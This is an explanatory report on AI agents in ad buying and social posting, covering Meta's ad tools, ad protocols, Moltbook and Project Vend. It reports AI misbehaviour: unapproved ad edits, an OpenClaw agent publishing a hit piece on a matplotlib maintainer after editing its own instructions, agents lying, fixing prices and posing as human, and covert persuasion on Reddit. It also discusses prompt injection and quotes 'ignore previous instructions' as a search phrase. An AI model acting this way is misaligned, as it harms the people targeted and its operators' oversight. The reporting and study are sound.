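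In October, Meta was expanding its business assistant so that it could generate parts of an ad, update the ad's targeting and change its budget, according to Hutchinson's *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Ad Week 2026* (2026). Advertisers would also be able to create campaigns through conversation and turn still images into video, according to Meio & Mensagem's *Meta lança ferramentas e agentes de IA para anunciantes* (2026).

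By early December 2026, Meta had automated most of the buying and had released or announced tools for most of the creative work. It is less clear that any business can supply just an image and a budget and get a good campaign back. The October tools seem to need an advertiser to keep giving instructions, so they are closer to a capable assistant than to full automation.

A fully generated campaign could still require the owner to review and approve the ads before they run. The complaints about Meta's current tools mostly concern changes that nobody approved.

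### Ads that changed without approval

In October 2026, the online bookseller Bookshop.org reported that one of its Meta ads contained an illustration that nobody at the company had made. An account update had opted the company into a generative AI feature, which added the illustration to an ad that people had designed. Bookshop.org has since turned off all of Meta's AI ad features, according to *Meta's AI rewrites the ads. From October 30, advertisers carry the risk* (Rijo, 2026), which drew on Adweek's reporting.

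The ad agency Exverus told Adweek that Meta's AI had added links, translated text and generated images from brands' own photos, sometimes in campaigns where nobody had turned these features on. The agency pulled live ads to remove the changes.

These complaints come from one company and one agency, so they don't show how common the problem is, but they illustrate why approving an ad before launch isn't enough if the platform can edit it afterwards. According to *Meta makes advertisers solely responsible for its AI ad edits* (Rijo, 2026), advertisers who don't want these edits have to keep turning the features off campaign by campaign, and Meta's new terms make advertisers responsible for the results.

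The reported edits were unwanted, but nobody said they introduced false claims about a product. Edits like these easily could. A translation might turn a "water-resistant" jacket into a "waterproof" one, and an owner who doesn't speak the language wouldn't notice. A generated picture might show a bicycle with lights that the shop doesn't include.

Three Meta engineers wrote that one of the company's agents worked in demonstrations but began hallucinating in real use. They replaced it with a more constrained system of 14 specialised agents. A program with fixed rules assigns each job to an agent, and a language model does the reasoning in only one of seven steps. About two-thirds of the system's changes go through without significant human edits.

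### Agents that connect from outside

An advertiser can also use an agent that doesn't belong to the platform. The agent usually connects through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024. According to *Explaining MCP* (Rijo, 2026), the software around the model gets a list of the operations another system offers, calls one of them and receives a structured answer.

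Suppose the owner of the bicycle shop asks Claude to find the ads that brought in the most repair jobs and run more ads like them. Claude gets a list of operations from the ad platform, requests last month's results and drafts a new campaign. Whether it can launch the campaign depends on the platform and the permissions the owner has given it.

Platforms differ in how much they let agents do. X offers agents 23 tools, ten of which can change a live ad account. Any campaign an agent creates starts out paused, but this works as a human approval step only if the agent can't start the campaign itself with another of the ten tools.

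Adform, a European ad technology company, was more cautious at first. In July 2026, it gave agents 29 skills that could read data but not change anything. It has since described a wider connection to more than 800 functions, which Dell and the advertising group Publicis have tried (Rijo, *Adform says AI assistants can access 800 of its ad platform capabilities*, 2026). Amazon began a closed test of its MCP connection in November 2025. Meta announced broader links to outside AI tools in October 2026 (Engage, *Meta porta gli agenti AI in Ads Manager*, 2026).

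### Two competing standards

MCP lets an agent use a platform's tools, but it doesn't define what an ad campaign is. If every seller describes its ad space differently, a buyer's agent has to learn each seller's system. Two competing standards are meant to fix this.

**The Ad Context Protocol (AdCP)** came out on 15 October 2025. Its six founding companies include Yahoo and the ad technology firms Scope3 and PubMatic. The protocol defines nine basic tasks for finding ad space, creating campaigns, managing ads and improving results. With AdCP, a buyer's agent can send a brief to several sellers' agents, compare their offers and set up a campaign with the seller it chooses. The protocol also has a role for "creative agents", which build, resize and preview ads (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining creative agent*).

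In February 2026, the IAB Tech Lab, a standards body for online advertising, named its own effort **Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP)**. AAMP builds on existing industry standards such as OpenRTB, which ad systems use to exchange bids. One part lets companies run an agent's code inside an auction system. The code must declare the changes it would make, and the system can refuse them. AAMP also has a public register of agents, which had ten entries in March 2026. The IAB Tech Lab released version 2.3 in July to make the protocols more practical for real campaigns, according to MediaPost's *Tech Lab Updates Agentic Protocols, Releases AAMP 2.3* (2026).

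The IAB Tech Lab's chief operating officer counted 13 functions that both AAMP and AdCP cover (Rijo, 2026, *AAMP and AdCP overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab COO says*). The main difference is that AAMP extends the technology the industry already uses, while AdCP describes what a system must do without specifying how.

Jochen Schlosser, Adform's chief technology and product officer, said in September 2026 that very little spending passed through either standard (Rijo (2026), in *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*). He isn't neutral, because Adform would have to pay engineers to support both, but a company that sells ad software has little reason to understate demand for it. *What Happened To Agentic Media Buying?* (2026), a MediaPost commentary from July, reported some adoption, slowed by the dispute over standards.

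Schlosser also doubted that advertisers want to leave everything to an agent. In his view, people "don't crave for autonomy they crave for assistance". For example, a medium-sized company that wants to advertise on streaming television may not know which broadcasters to call. An agent can find them without permission to spend anything.

### Campaigns that agents have bought

The best-documented campaign advertised drinks from Geloso Beverage Group between December 2025 and January 2026. MediaPost reported that AI agents had planned and carried out the entire campaign. Digiday's *Butler/Till's first agentic media buying tests cut media and supply chain costs* gives a more detailed account, in which people made some of the decisions:

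1. Staff at the ad agency Butler/Till wrote a brief.
2. The agency's agent, which ran on Claude, told PubMatic's system which kinds of ads and audiences it wanted.
3. PubMatic's agent found suitable ad space.
4. Butler/Till's staff reviewed the ad space and approved it.
5. The agency's agent confirmed the choice, and PubMatic's existing software completed the purchase.

Butler/Till and PubMatic reported that fees to intermediaries fell by 82%, the campaign showed 40% more ads, and the price per thousand ads fell by 30%. The last two figures are largely the same result, because if a fixed budget buys 40% more ads, each ad costs about 29% less.

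Most of the saving seems to have come from avoiding a demand-side platform, the software that advertisers normally use to buy space from many publishers. The saving therefore isn't evidence that the agent chose better ads or audiences than a person would. A skilled buyer might also have avoided the platform, although PubMatic argues that the agent lets people do so without expert knowledge.

An outside verification firm, Jounce, checked the campaign and found that less than 1% of the ads had gone to "made-for-advertising" sites, which exist mainly to show ads. PubMatic put the figure at zero, according to Marketing Dive. Viewers watched 98% of the videos to the end, but neither that completion rate nor the audit shows whether people bought more drinks.

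Other campaigns have less evidence behind them. In May 2026, the billboard technology company Broadsign announced that its agent and an ad agency's agent had used AdCP to plan and book billboards for Lot of Happiness, a Dutch charity lottery. The agents worked with "human oversight and guardrails", PPC Land (2026) reported, but Broadsign didn't say in the announcement what people checked. R2B2, which arranged a deal in the Czech Republic for the satellite TV service Skylink, said that agents negotiated and bought the ad space without anyone stepping in during the transaction (PPC Land).

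| Campaign | What people did | Main published result | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geloso drinks | Wrote the brief and approved the ad space | Price per thousand ads fell by 30% | Butler/Till and PubMatic |
| Lot of Happiness billboards | Unspecified oversight | None beyond the completed campaign | Broadsign |
| Streaming TV ads for a carmaker in France | Gave the agent instructions in ordinary language | Setup took about 70% less time | Magnite |

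Butler/Till declined to disclose its budget, and the announcements for the other two campaigns in the table gave none, so it is unclear whether these agents managed large sums or small trial budgets. Failures are also less likely to appear, because the companies that supplied the technology chose which campaigns to publicise.

A June 2026 report by DataBeat found that conventional buyers had a 13.4% advantage over AI agents in the price per thousand ads, in at least one comparison that PPC Land cites. If this means that conventional buyers paid less for similar ads, it contradicts the Geloso result. Because a cheap ad can also be a bad one, neither result settles which buyer gets more for its money.

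Faster setup is the most believable benefit. Filling in campaign settings is tedious work that agents should be good at, and both PubMatic and Magnite report large time savings. An agency can also check setup time for itself more easily than it can check an ad's effect on sales.

### When the seller also measures the result

An advertiser on Meta can use Meta's software to create an ad, choose its audience, bid for the space and count the sales that follow. Meta earns more when the advertiser spends more, so it has an interest in every one of those decisions. A shopping agent whose developer takes a commission has a similar conflict of interest, but the shopper can inspect the purchase, whereas an advertiser can't see whether a customer would have bought something without the ad.

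The usual way to count sales, called attribution, makes this worse. A platform credits an ad with a sale if the customer clicked on the ad, or in some cases only saw it, within a certain period before buying. The platform can therefore exaggerate what the ads achieved even if it counts every sale accurately.

Suppose the bicycle shop spends $1,000 on ads that reach 10,000 people, and 100 of them buy something. If the platform credits the ads with all 100 sales, each sale cost $10 in advertising. If the shop makes $40 on each sale, it seems to have made a profit of $3,000 after paying for the ads.

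Suppose the shop had also randomly chosen another 10,000 similar people not to see the ads, and 80 of them bought something anyway. The ads then produced only about 20 extra sales, at a cost of $50 each, and the shop lost $200.

Automatic bidding can widen this gap even when no one is dishonest. Software set to maximize recorded sales will bid high for people who are already likely to buy, such as the customer who left a helmet in the basket. Some of them would have bought without seeing an ad.

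In a 2012 experiment, eBay stopped buying ads on some search engines for people who searched for its name. Almost all the clicks it lost came back through the free search results, so eBay had been paying for visitors it would have got anyway. This is an extreme case, because people who search for "eBay" already want to go there. Ads for an unknown bicycle shop may make much more difference.

The platforms reply that their automation has performed well in tests. When Meta launched Advantage+ shopping campaigns in 2022, it cited 15 experiments in which these campaigns cut the cost per purchase by 12% compared with advertisers' usual campaigns. Fifteen experiments are better evidence than a single success story, but if they counted purchases attributed to ads, rather than purchases the ads caused, they would favour a system that finds people who were about to buy anyway. Meta also chose which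 experiments to publish.

Meta and Google also offer tests that withhold ads from a random group, which deals with the main problem with attribution. The advertiser still has to trust the platform to form the groups, and to count the sales unless it checks them against its own orders.

The platforms can also point out that advertisers keep buying ads. Meta's advertising revenue rose 26% to $63.06 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 10% more ads shown and a 14% higher average price, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Advertisers with good records of their own would probably not keep paying more for ads that didn't work. But many small businesses rely on the platform's figures, and they would also bid more if those figures overstated sales.

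An outside agent can help if it works only for the advertiser and has access to the shop's own records. Many of the new agents don't work only for the advertiser. For example, Magnite, which earns its money by helping publishers sell ads, supplied both the buying agent and the selling agent in the French carmaker's campaign. Butler/Till used its own agent for the Geloso campaign, but PubMatic, which also works for publishers, supplied the agent that selected the ad space.

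A business can run a basic test on its own to see whether its ads bring in orders. It stops advertising in a few randomly chosen towns for a month, continues in the others and compares the orders. An agent could run most of the test if the owner let it pause ads and read the order records. A small shop might have to run the test for much longer, because a real effect would be hard to tell from chance with only a few orders a week in each town.

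## How agents post on social media

The owner of the bicycle shop might also let an agent use the shop's Instagram account to announce new stock, answer questions and thank customers for their photos. The shop would then have an automated account, meaning that software writes and publishes the posts.

Some agents already post with very little supervision. On Moltbook, a network built for AI agents, tens of thousands have posted on a regular schedule, mostly following instructions their users wrote in advance. People have usually supervised the best-documented accounts on ordinary social networks more closely, by reading drafts or switching the agent on and off. Agents have flooded a forum with comments and published an attack on a named person, but there is much less evidence about how much they change what people believe.

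### The posting loop

An agent goes through a longer cycle than a scheduling tool does. For the bicycle shop, it might look like this:

1. A timer starts the agent every four hours, or a new comment does.
2. The agent reads the feed, including replies, mentions and private messages.
3. The model decides whether to post or reply, and writes a draft.
4. If the user has set up a check, the draft waits for the owner or goes to a second program.
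5. The software publishes the post through the network's API or a browser.
6. In a later cycle, the agent reads the likes and replies.
7. It adjusts what it posts next. Some agents can also rewrite their own instructions.

The fourth step is easy to leave out, but it is the last chance to stop a bad post before anyone reads it. By the time the owner deletes the post, customers may have seen it or taken screenshots.

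Agents on Moltbook typically wake every four hours or more, browse the site, decide whether to post and go dormant again (Li, 2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*). OpenClaw calls the timer that wakes them a "heartbeat". Two text files guide each agent. One describes that agent's personality, and the other, from Moltbook, explains how to use the site and suggests what to post, such as something the agent had "helped your human with today". In the network's first days, about 17% of posts referred to "my human". Readers who had not seen Moltbook's file could easily have taken the phrase for a custom that the agents had invented.

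Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found in *Form Without Function* that agents on Moltbook ignored general guidance such as "stay on topic" until it became an explicit step in their checklist. Adding a step that sends every complaint to a person may therefore result in more care than writing "be careful with complaints" in the agent's personality file.

Reading the feed exposes the agent to prompt injection. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) searched 2.6 million Moltbook posts for typical injection phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and found matches in 0.35% of them. At that rate, an agent that read 50 random posts every four hours would meet about one such post a day. The search would have flagged some harmless posts and missed subtler attacks.

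### Who readers think is posting

The same loop can run accounts that look very different to readers. The shop's agent could answer customers from an account labeled as software. It could post from the owner's personal account, where friends would assume the owner wrote the posts. Or it could run fifty accounts that pose as satisfied customers.

The fake customers would deceive readers even if the owner approved each of their posts. An approval step helps the owner catch the agent's mistakes, but it doesn't stop an owner who wants to deceive readers.

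Agents that reply to fans on a creator's behalf fall between the first two kinds, because they imitate a particular person but may carry a label. Digiday's *Creators turn to agentic AI to manage fan engagement* describes three creators who were experimenting with agents to answer comments and direct messages. They uploaded their own writing to tools such as Soopra so the agent would sound like them. One of them, the writer and film producer Marcella Cortland, also kept a daily journal for the agent to learn from.

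These agents can decide when and how to answer. The creators don't seem to have approved each reply, but they limited where and when the agents worked. Paige Piskin turned her agent on and off depending on how many messages she was getting, and said it was clearly labelled. All three creators kept their agents away from sponsored posts, where a strange reply could embarrass an advertiser. Some advertisers' contracts also ban AI from the creative process.

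The creators were happy with the results, and two said their fans were too. Digiday also quotes an AI analyst, Allison Harbin, who warned that an agent's answers tend to stray from the topic as a conversation goes on. Digiday gives no measurements to support either view. A creator could count the mistakes in a random sample of the longest conversations, where Harbin's warning suggests they are most likely.

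### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is an AI model with an account on X. Its developer, Andy Ayrey, has given differing descriptions of how independently it posts. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Truth Terminal grew out of research into how language models behave without their usual constraints. Ayrey built software that lets the model open applications, browse the web and talk to other AI systems. The model reads its feed on X and drafts responses, sometimes dozens a day.

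In October 2024, the Daily Dot reported that Ayrey had the account's login details but said he didn't post from it. He had deleted two posts and was monitoring the model in real time. He has also said that the model can't post without his input, and that making it completely autonomous would be easy but "irresponsible". The arrangement may have changed, or "input" may mean only that he approves drafts. Either way, Truth Terminal is better described as semi-autonomous.

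The account became famous for the money it attracted. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and Ayrey says Andreessen first checked privately that the model was autonomous. Andreessen didn't respond to questions about this, according to the BBC's *An AI became a crypto millionaire* (2025). On 10 October 2024, an anonymous account replied to one of the model's posts with a link to a new cryptocurrency, GOAT, named after a meme the model often posted about. Traders promoted the coin, and the model's holding was soon worth over a million dollars.

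Truth Terminal affected the market for a coin that, by Ayrey's account, neither he nor the model created. It isn't clear how much of this effect came from what the posts said. Traders knew an AI was writing them, and the novelty of a coin linked to an AI was part of the attraction, so the same words from an unknown human account might have had no effect.

### How many agents are on Moltbook?

Moltbook opened on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-style forum where only agents are supposed to post, while people watch. Most early attention went to its size, which depends heavily on what one counts.

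Early in 2026, Moltbook claimed on its homepage to have more than 2.8 million agents, according to a screenshot in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). But the number of registrations meant little at first, because anyone could register huge numbers of agents with a short program. The security company Wiz found only 17,000 owners behind the first 1.5 million registered agents, or about 88 agents each. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports that by May, Meta had bought Moltbook and the site had just over 200,000 agents with some form of human verification.

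Far fewer agents were active than the number shown on the homepage. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) collected posts and comments from 181,585 agents between late January and mid-June. Only 30,076 of these, about 1% of the homepage number, had posted on a regular schedule and produced at least ten posts or comments.

### How much people directed

Li tried to separate agents that ran on their timers from agents that people prompted. An agent left alone should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person will prompt it at irregular intervals. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. If an agent's gaps are 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours, the coefficient is about 0.2. If they are 30 minutes, 30 minutes, 1 hour and 14 hours, the average is still 4 hours, but the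 coefficient is about 1.4.

The study covered 9,838 agents with at least five posts over two weeks. It classified the 15.3% with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous, and the 54.8% with a coefficient above 1 as human-influenced. The other 29.9% fell in between.

The first figure is probably too low. Suppose an agent wakes exactly every four hours but posts only when it finds something interesting. If it posts in each cycle with probability p, independently of the other cycles, its coefficient is √(1 − p). An agent that posts in half of its cycles has a coefficient of 0.71, which puts it in the middle group even if nobody has intervened for weeks. Skipping cycles at random can't raise the coefficient above 1, but running the agent on a computer that is sometimes switched off could. Regular timing also doesn't prove that an agent is acting on its own, since a person can schedule posts and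 dictate their content.

Li checked the method mainly by using a shutdown of about 44 hours that followed a security breach and reset every agent's login. In the first six hours after Moltbook reopened, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits the idea that people had to reconnect their agents by hand. However, Li also reports that the share of regular agents jumped to 47.9% over the first few days, and explains that these agents needed no manual reconnection. The two explanations conflict, which makes the check less convincing.

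Users can also direct an agent without prompting each post. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the agents as closer to "a programmable persona" than to independent actors, because people write the files that determine what an agent believes and discusses. Lai and colleagues surveyed 53 owners and found that 94% had changed their agent's setup, about two-thirds of them at least weekly. These owners seem to give their agents general permission to post, then correct them often. The typical owner may be less attentive, because the survey covered only owners of agents whose posts differed from those of other agents, and fewer than one in five of those invited gave a usable answer.

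### What the agents posted

Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents discussed their own consciousness, issued manifestos against humanity and founded Crustafarianism, a religion about crustaceans. Li traced six such themes back to their first posts and found that none had started with a clearly autonomous agent. This is weak evidence that people wrote those posts, because if only 15% of agents count as autonomous, six agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about 37% of the time. Li also found that all six themes became less common after the shutdown, which could mean that people had been driving them or that interest in them had faded.

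Most posts were more ordinary. Gautam and colleagues classified 64% of posts over 78 days as related to cryptocurrency, but their filter counted any post with a dollar sign followed by a few capital letters. That figure is less reliable than the finding that 14% of posts had the same author and title as another post.

The agents also rarely reciprocated when another agent commented on their posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues measured this reciprocity at 3.3%, compared with 22–60% on human networks. They found that about 65% of comments had no argumentative connection to the post they answered.

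Lai and colleagues measured how repetitive the agents were. They converted each post into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the average distance between an author's posts in the same week. Two unrelated Reddit posts are about 0.89 apart. The average was 0.79 for a group of Reddit users and 0.49 for comparable agents, and the agents' average fell by 0.013 a week over their first four weeks. The measure also picks up length, topic and stock phrases, so it doesn't measure only originality. But 63.5% of the owners surveyed also noticed repetition and said they often saw different agents make the same point.

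Owners whose agents wrote varied posts didn't intervene more often than other owners. In interviews, they described giving their agents a wide range of material and revising it when the posts became dull. One owner, whose agent was "always responding to the same stuff", widened its subject from food prices to finance. A shop that leaves its agent alone with a product list will probably get repetitive posts.

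### The open database

Moltbook's founder said he had left all of the site's coding to AI. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how the company's researchers found a database key within minutes in the code that the site sends to every visitor's browser. Such a key can be harmless if the database has rules about who may see which rows, but Moltbook's had none, so the key gave access to the whole database.

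The exposed data included 1.5 million login tokens for agents, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained passwords for other services. Anyone with an agent's token could post as that agent. The researchers also found that they could edit any post on the site, and they changed one to prove it.

For a network of agents, open editing of posts may be worse than leaked email addresses. An attacker could have put a prompt injection into a popular post, and thousands of agents might have read it on their next heartbeat, including some with access to their users' email or computers. Owners also couldn't rely on posts as a record of what an agent had done, because someone else might have written under its name. Wiz first contacted Moltbook on the evening of 31 January, and the last fix came a little over three hours later.

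### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the Python plotting library matplotlib. Much of what is known comes from Shambaugh's series of blog posts, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, which also quotes the agent's anonymous operator.

The operator had set the agent up to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The agent scheduled its own reminders to look for replies, and it had to blog often about its work. When it reported a comment on a fix, in effect asking for approval, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

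Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes Matplotlib's rule that a person who understands the changes must take responsibility for any new code. The agent had also picked a task that the project reserves for beginners to learn from. Shambaugh closed the submission as a matter of routine.

The agent replied with a link to a blog post and the words "Judge the code, not the coder" (Willison, 2026). The post was about 1,100 words long. It accused Shambaugh of discrimination and hypocrisy, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*. The agent later published an apology but left the original post online.

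The operator said nobody reviewed the attack before it appeared. The operator had asked for the blog to "just read what it was doing" without getting messages. The blog was therefore the record of the agent's actions, but it was public, so the operator could not read the attack before everyone else. After the agent reported negative reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional". The agent kept running for another six days.

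The operator had also put the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts to protect the operator's personal data. This was sensible, but it did not protect Shambaugh. Requiring approval before each blog post would have given the operator a chance to stop the attack, assuming they read the post.

The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down", but also "Don't be an asshole". The file contained no request to attack anyone. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared.

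It remains uncertain whether the agent acted alone. The operator denied ordering the attack, although one sentence of the operator's statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Given the sentences around it, that sentence is probably missing a "not". Shambaugh analysed GitHub records and found that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours, with the attack coming eight hours in. This makes it unlikely that a person did everything by hand, but the records would look the same if the operator had given one short instruction. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no agent.

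The attack didn't get the code accepted, but Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. This is one person's impression of comments about himself, and people who comment aren't typical readers. Still, it suggests that an agent's version of events can persuade some people if they see it first. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had invented, and later admitted the error.

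### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Researchers from the University of Zurich tried to measure influence more systematically on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted AI-generated comments there from dozens of accounts without telling anyone. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that the researchers reviewed the comments before posting them, so this was not a test of unattended agents.

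In a secret experiment on Reddit users, researchers' accounts posted more than a thousand AI-written comments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that some accounts used invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers claimed that the AI's comments were three to six times more persuasive than people's, according to PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*.

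That figure is weak evidence of how well AI argues. A person who falsely claimed to be a trauma counsellor might also be more persuasive than the average commenter, so the lies may explain part of the effect. The researchers' review could have removed weak AI comments, while nobody filtered the human ones. Someone who concedes a point in a friendly debate forum may also return to their old opinion a week later. The researchers decided not to publish, so other scientists can't easily settle these questions.

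The main ethical objection was that the experiment included people without their consent, on a forum whose rules banned undisclosed AI. According to Ho (2025), the university's ethics committee had reviewed the project, which consisted of this study and three others. The university at first stood by its approval, though it had given the lead researcher a warning (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). It later said it would investigate and review how it assesses such research.

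The researchers argued that the study's benefits outweighed its risks because it explored a threat that malicious users could pose anyway. This argument has some merit, since people who know they are debating an AI may respond differently. But according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025), the forum's moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with data from the same forum without experimenting on anyone who hadn't consented. Reddit banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

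The 2026 study of eBook shoppers avoided some of these problems because the researchers chose the promoted books at random. But those shoppers were talking to an assistant about what to buy, which is quite different from coming across a stranger's comment in a feed.

### Many accounts with one operator

The clearest measurements of coordinated AI accounts come from Moltbook. Li found that four accounts, including EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan, had written 131,399 comments, about 32% of all comments in the data. They posted nearly all of these on 5 February. When two or more of the accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart.

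Li concludes that one person controlled all four accounts. The timing makes coordination very likely, but the comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, so several people may have been involved. Because of that variety, a filter for repeated text would have missed the accounts. Checking the timing of comments would have caught them, at least until the operator added random delays. The accounts' share of comments fell to 0.5% in the following days, after Moltbook intervened.

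This shows that a few accounts can dominate a young network with weak defences, but not that they persuaded anybody. Most of their readers were other agents. *When Agents Talk* reports similar campaigns, in which people got around Moltbook's checks to post spam and prompt injections in bulk. An injection campaign works if a single agent with access to a wallet or mailbox follows the instruction, even if nobody's opinion changes.

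Shambaugh expects worse, and argues that one person with a hundred agents could collect information about thousands of people and publish false stories about them. Each part of this forecast has some support. Agents have written an attack on a named person, posted in enormous volume and, with human help, passed as people on Reddit for months. But no case described here combined all three, or showed that unattended agents had shifted the views of a large human audience. Moltbook's comment counts are not evidence of such a shift. Still, the lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because the moderators didn't notice the Zurich accounts for four months.

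### Rules at Reddit, X and Meta

Reddit has the most explicit recent rules. On 25 March 2026, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, published a policy titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). On 31 March, Reddit began putting an "App" label on the profiles of accounts that use automation in permitted ways. Developers can register their accounts to receive the label, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

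Reddit also asks some accounts to show that a human is behind them. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that these checks are rare and triggered by signs of automated posting. Users can pass with a passkey or a face scan on their own device, and Reddit may restrict accounts that fail.

A face scan shows that a person is present, but not who writes the posts. The owner of an OpenClaw agent could pass the check in a few seconds and then hand the account back to the agent. The check would be more effective against someone with a thousand accounts, who would have to pass it repeatedly. It might not have affected the Zurich accounts, since researchers were there to pass it and the accounts commented slowly.

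Reddit removes an average of about 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day, according to Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026). The figure doesn't measure how well enforcement works, because nobody knows how many accounts Reddit misses. It also includes crude spam unrelated to AI agents. Smaller sites may have fewer resources to remove bots. Digg, a rival to Reddit, shut down its app in early 2026 and blamed a surge of bots, according to TechSpot.

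X also has labels for what it considers good bots, and it has given AI a formal role in Community Notes, which lets users add context to misleading posts. Anyone with a verified phone number and email address who isn't already in the programme can build a bot that writes notes, and X can't see how the bot works, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. The bot can draft notes unattended, but a note appears publicly only if users who have disagreed in the past agree that it is helpful. Over three-quarters of the notes in the Review's analysis, by people and bots alike, were still unrated and so not shown publicly.

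Meta's best-known rule in this area targets deception more than automation. Since 2018 it has removed networks of accounts whose operators mislead people about who they are, a practice it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Fifty accounts posing as customers of the bicycle shop would break such a rule whether the owner or an agent wrote their posts, but an agent that openly answered questions for the shop would not. An agent that posts under its user's real name with the user's permission is a harder case, because readers may be wrong about who wrote the posts even though they know whose account it is.

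## What agents do when told to maximise profit or reach

The owner of the bicycle shop could give an agent a goal, such as selling as many bicycles or getting as many likes as possible, instead of a specific task. The agent would then decide what to say to customers and suppliers, perhaps without anyone reading it first. In experiments, some agents with goals like these have lied to suppliers, fixed prices with rivals and billed strangers for work they hadn't done. But researchers found no lies by one of the most profitable agents. How agents behave depends heavily on the model, and much of the evidence comes from simulations.

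### Training a model to win customers

A company can put a commercial goal in a model's instructions or train the model on what has worked before. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested the training approach with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Their instructions told them to stay faithful to the source material.

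For sales pitches, the training went like this:

1. The model read a product description and wrote two pitches, with its reasoning before each.
2. Twenty simulated customers read both pitches and chose one. GPT-4o mini played all of them, using short character descriptions.
3. The researchers kept the pitch that most customers preferred and discarded the other.
4. They trained the model to produce the winning pitch and the reasoning that led to it.

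A second method, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the customers' comments on each pitch.

Both methods can favour lying if false claims are persuasive, even though neither rewards it directly. Suppose 2% of a model's pitches contain a false claim, and a false pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time. About 2.4% of the winning pitches will then be false, so the model learns from pitches that are false slightly more often than its pitches overall.

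The table shows results for text feedback. An untrained model would win 50% of contests against itself. The last two columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged as misleading (for sales) or as containing figures that weren't in the source (for the other tasks).

| Task and model | Contests won against the untrained model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|
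| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

El and Zou's headline result for sales is a 6.3% gain alongside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different training methods. The 14% rise amounts to about three more misleading pitches per thousand. Invented figures in Qwen's social media posts increased much more.

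Greater success didn't consistently come with less honesty. Qwen's pitches became more misleading but won almost no extra customers, while Llama's posts became more popular and contained fewer invented figures. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people who were described by age, income and education level instead of a life story. Misleading pitches and populist language increased again, but on average, invented figures in campaign statements became neither more nor less common.

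The measure of disinformation is also crude. It caught a post that raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, but it would also flag a correct number that the model remembered from elsewhere.

El and Zou showed pairs of pitches to 38 people to test whether the simulated customers resembled real ones. The participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 56.2% of 925 choices, close to the result in the simulation, but they couldn't check the claims in the pitches. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. A real customer who received a plastic case could return it and leave a bad review, though perhaps too late to affect an agent judged on this week's sales.

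The simulation becomes more realistic if the customer is also an agent, because shopping agents respond to the wording of listings and a seller could train its model against a copy of the agent that will later do the buying. El and Zou also found that OpenAI's service for customising models rejected election material as training data but had no comparable block for sales or social media.

### An office shop that gave too much away

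An agent told to make money doesn't always act ruthlessly. In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with help from the AI safety company Andon Labs. The agent, named Claudius, lost money. Employees persuaded it to sell them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

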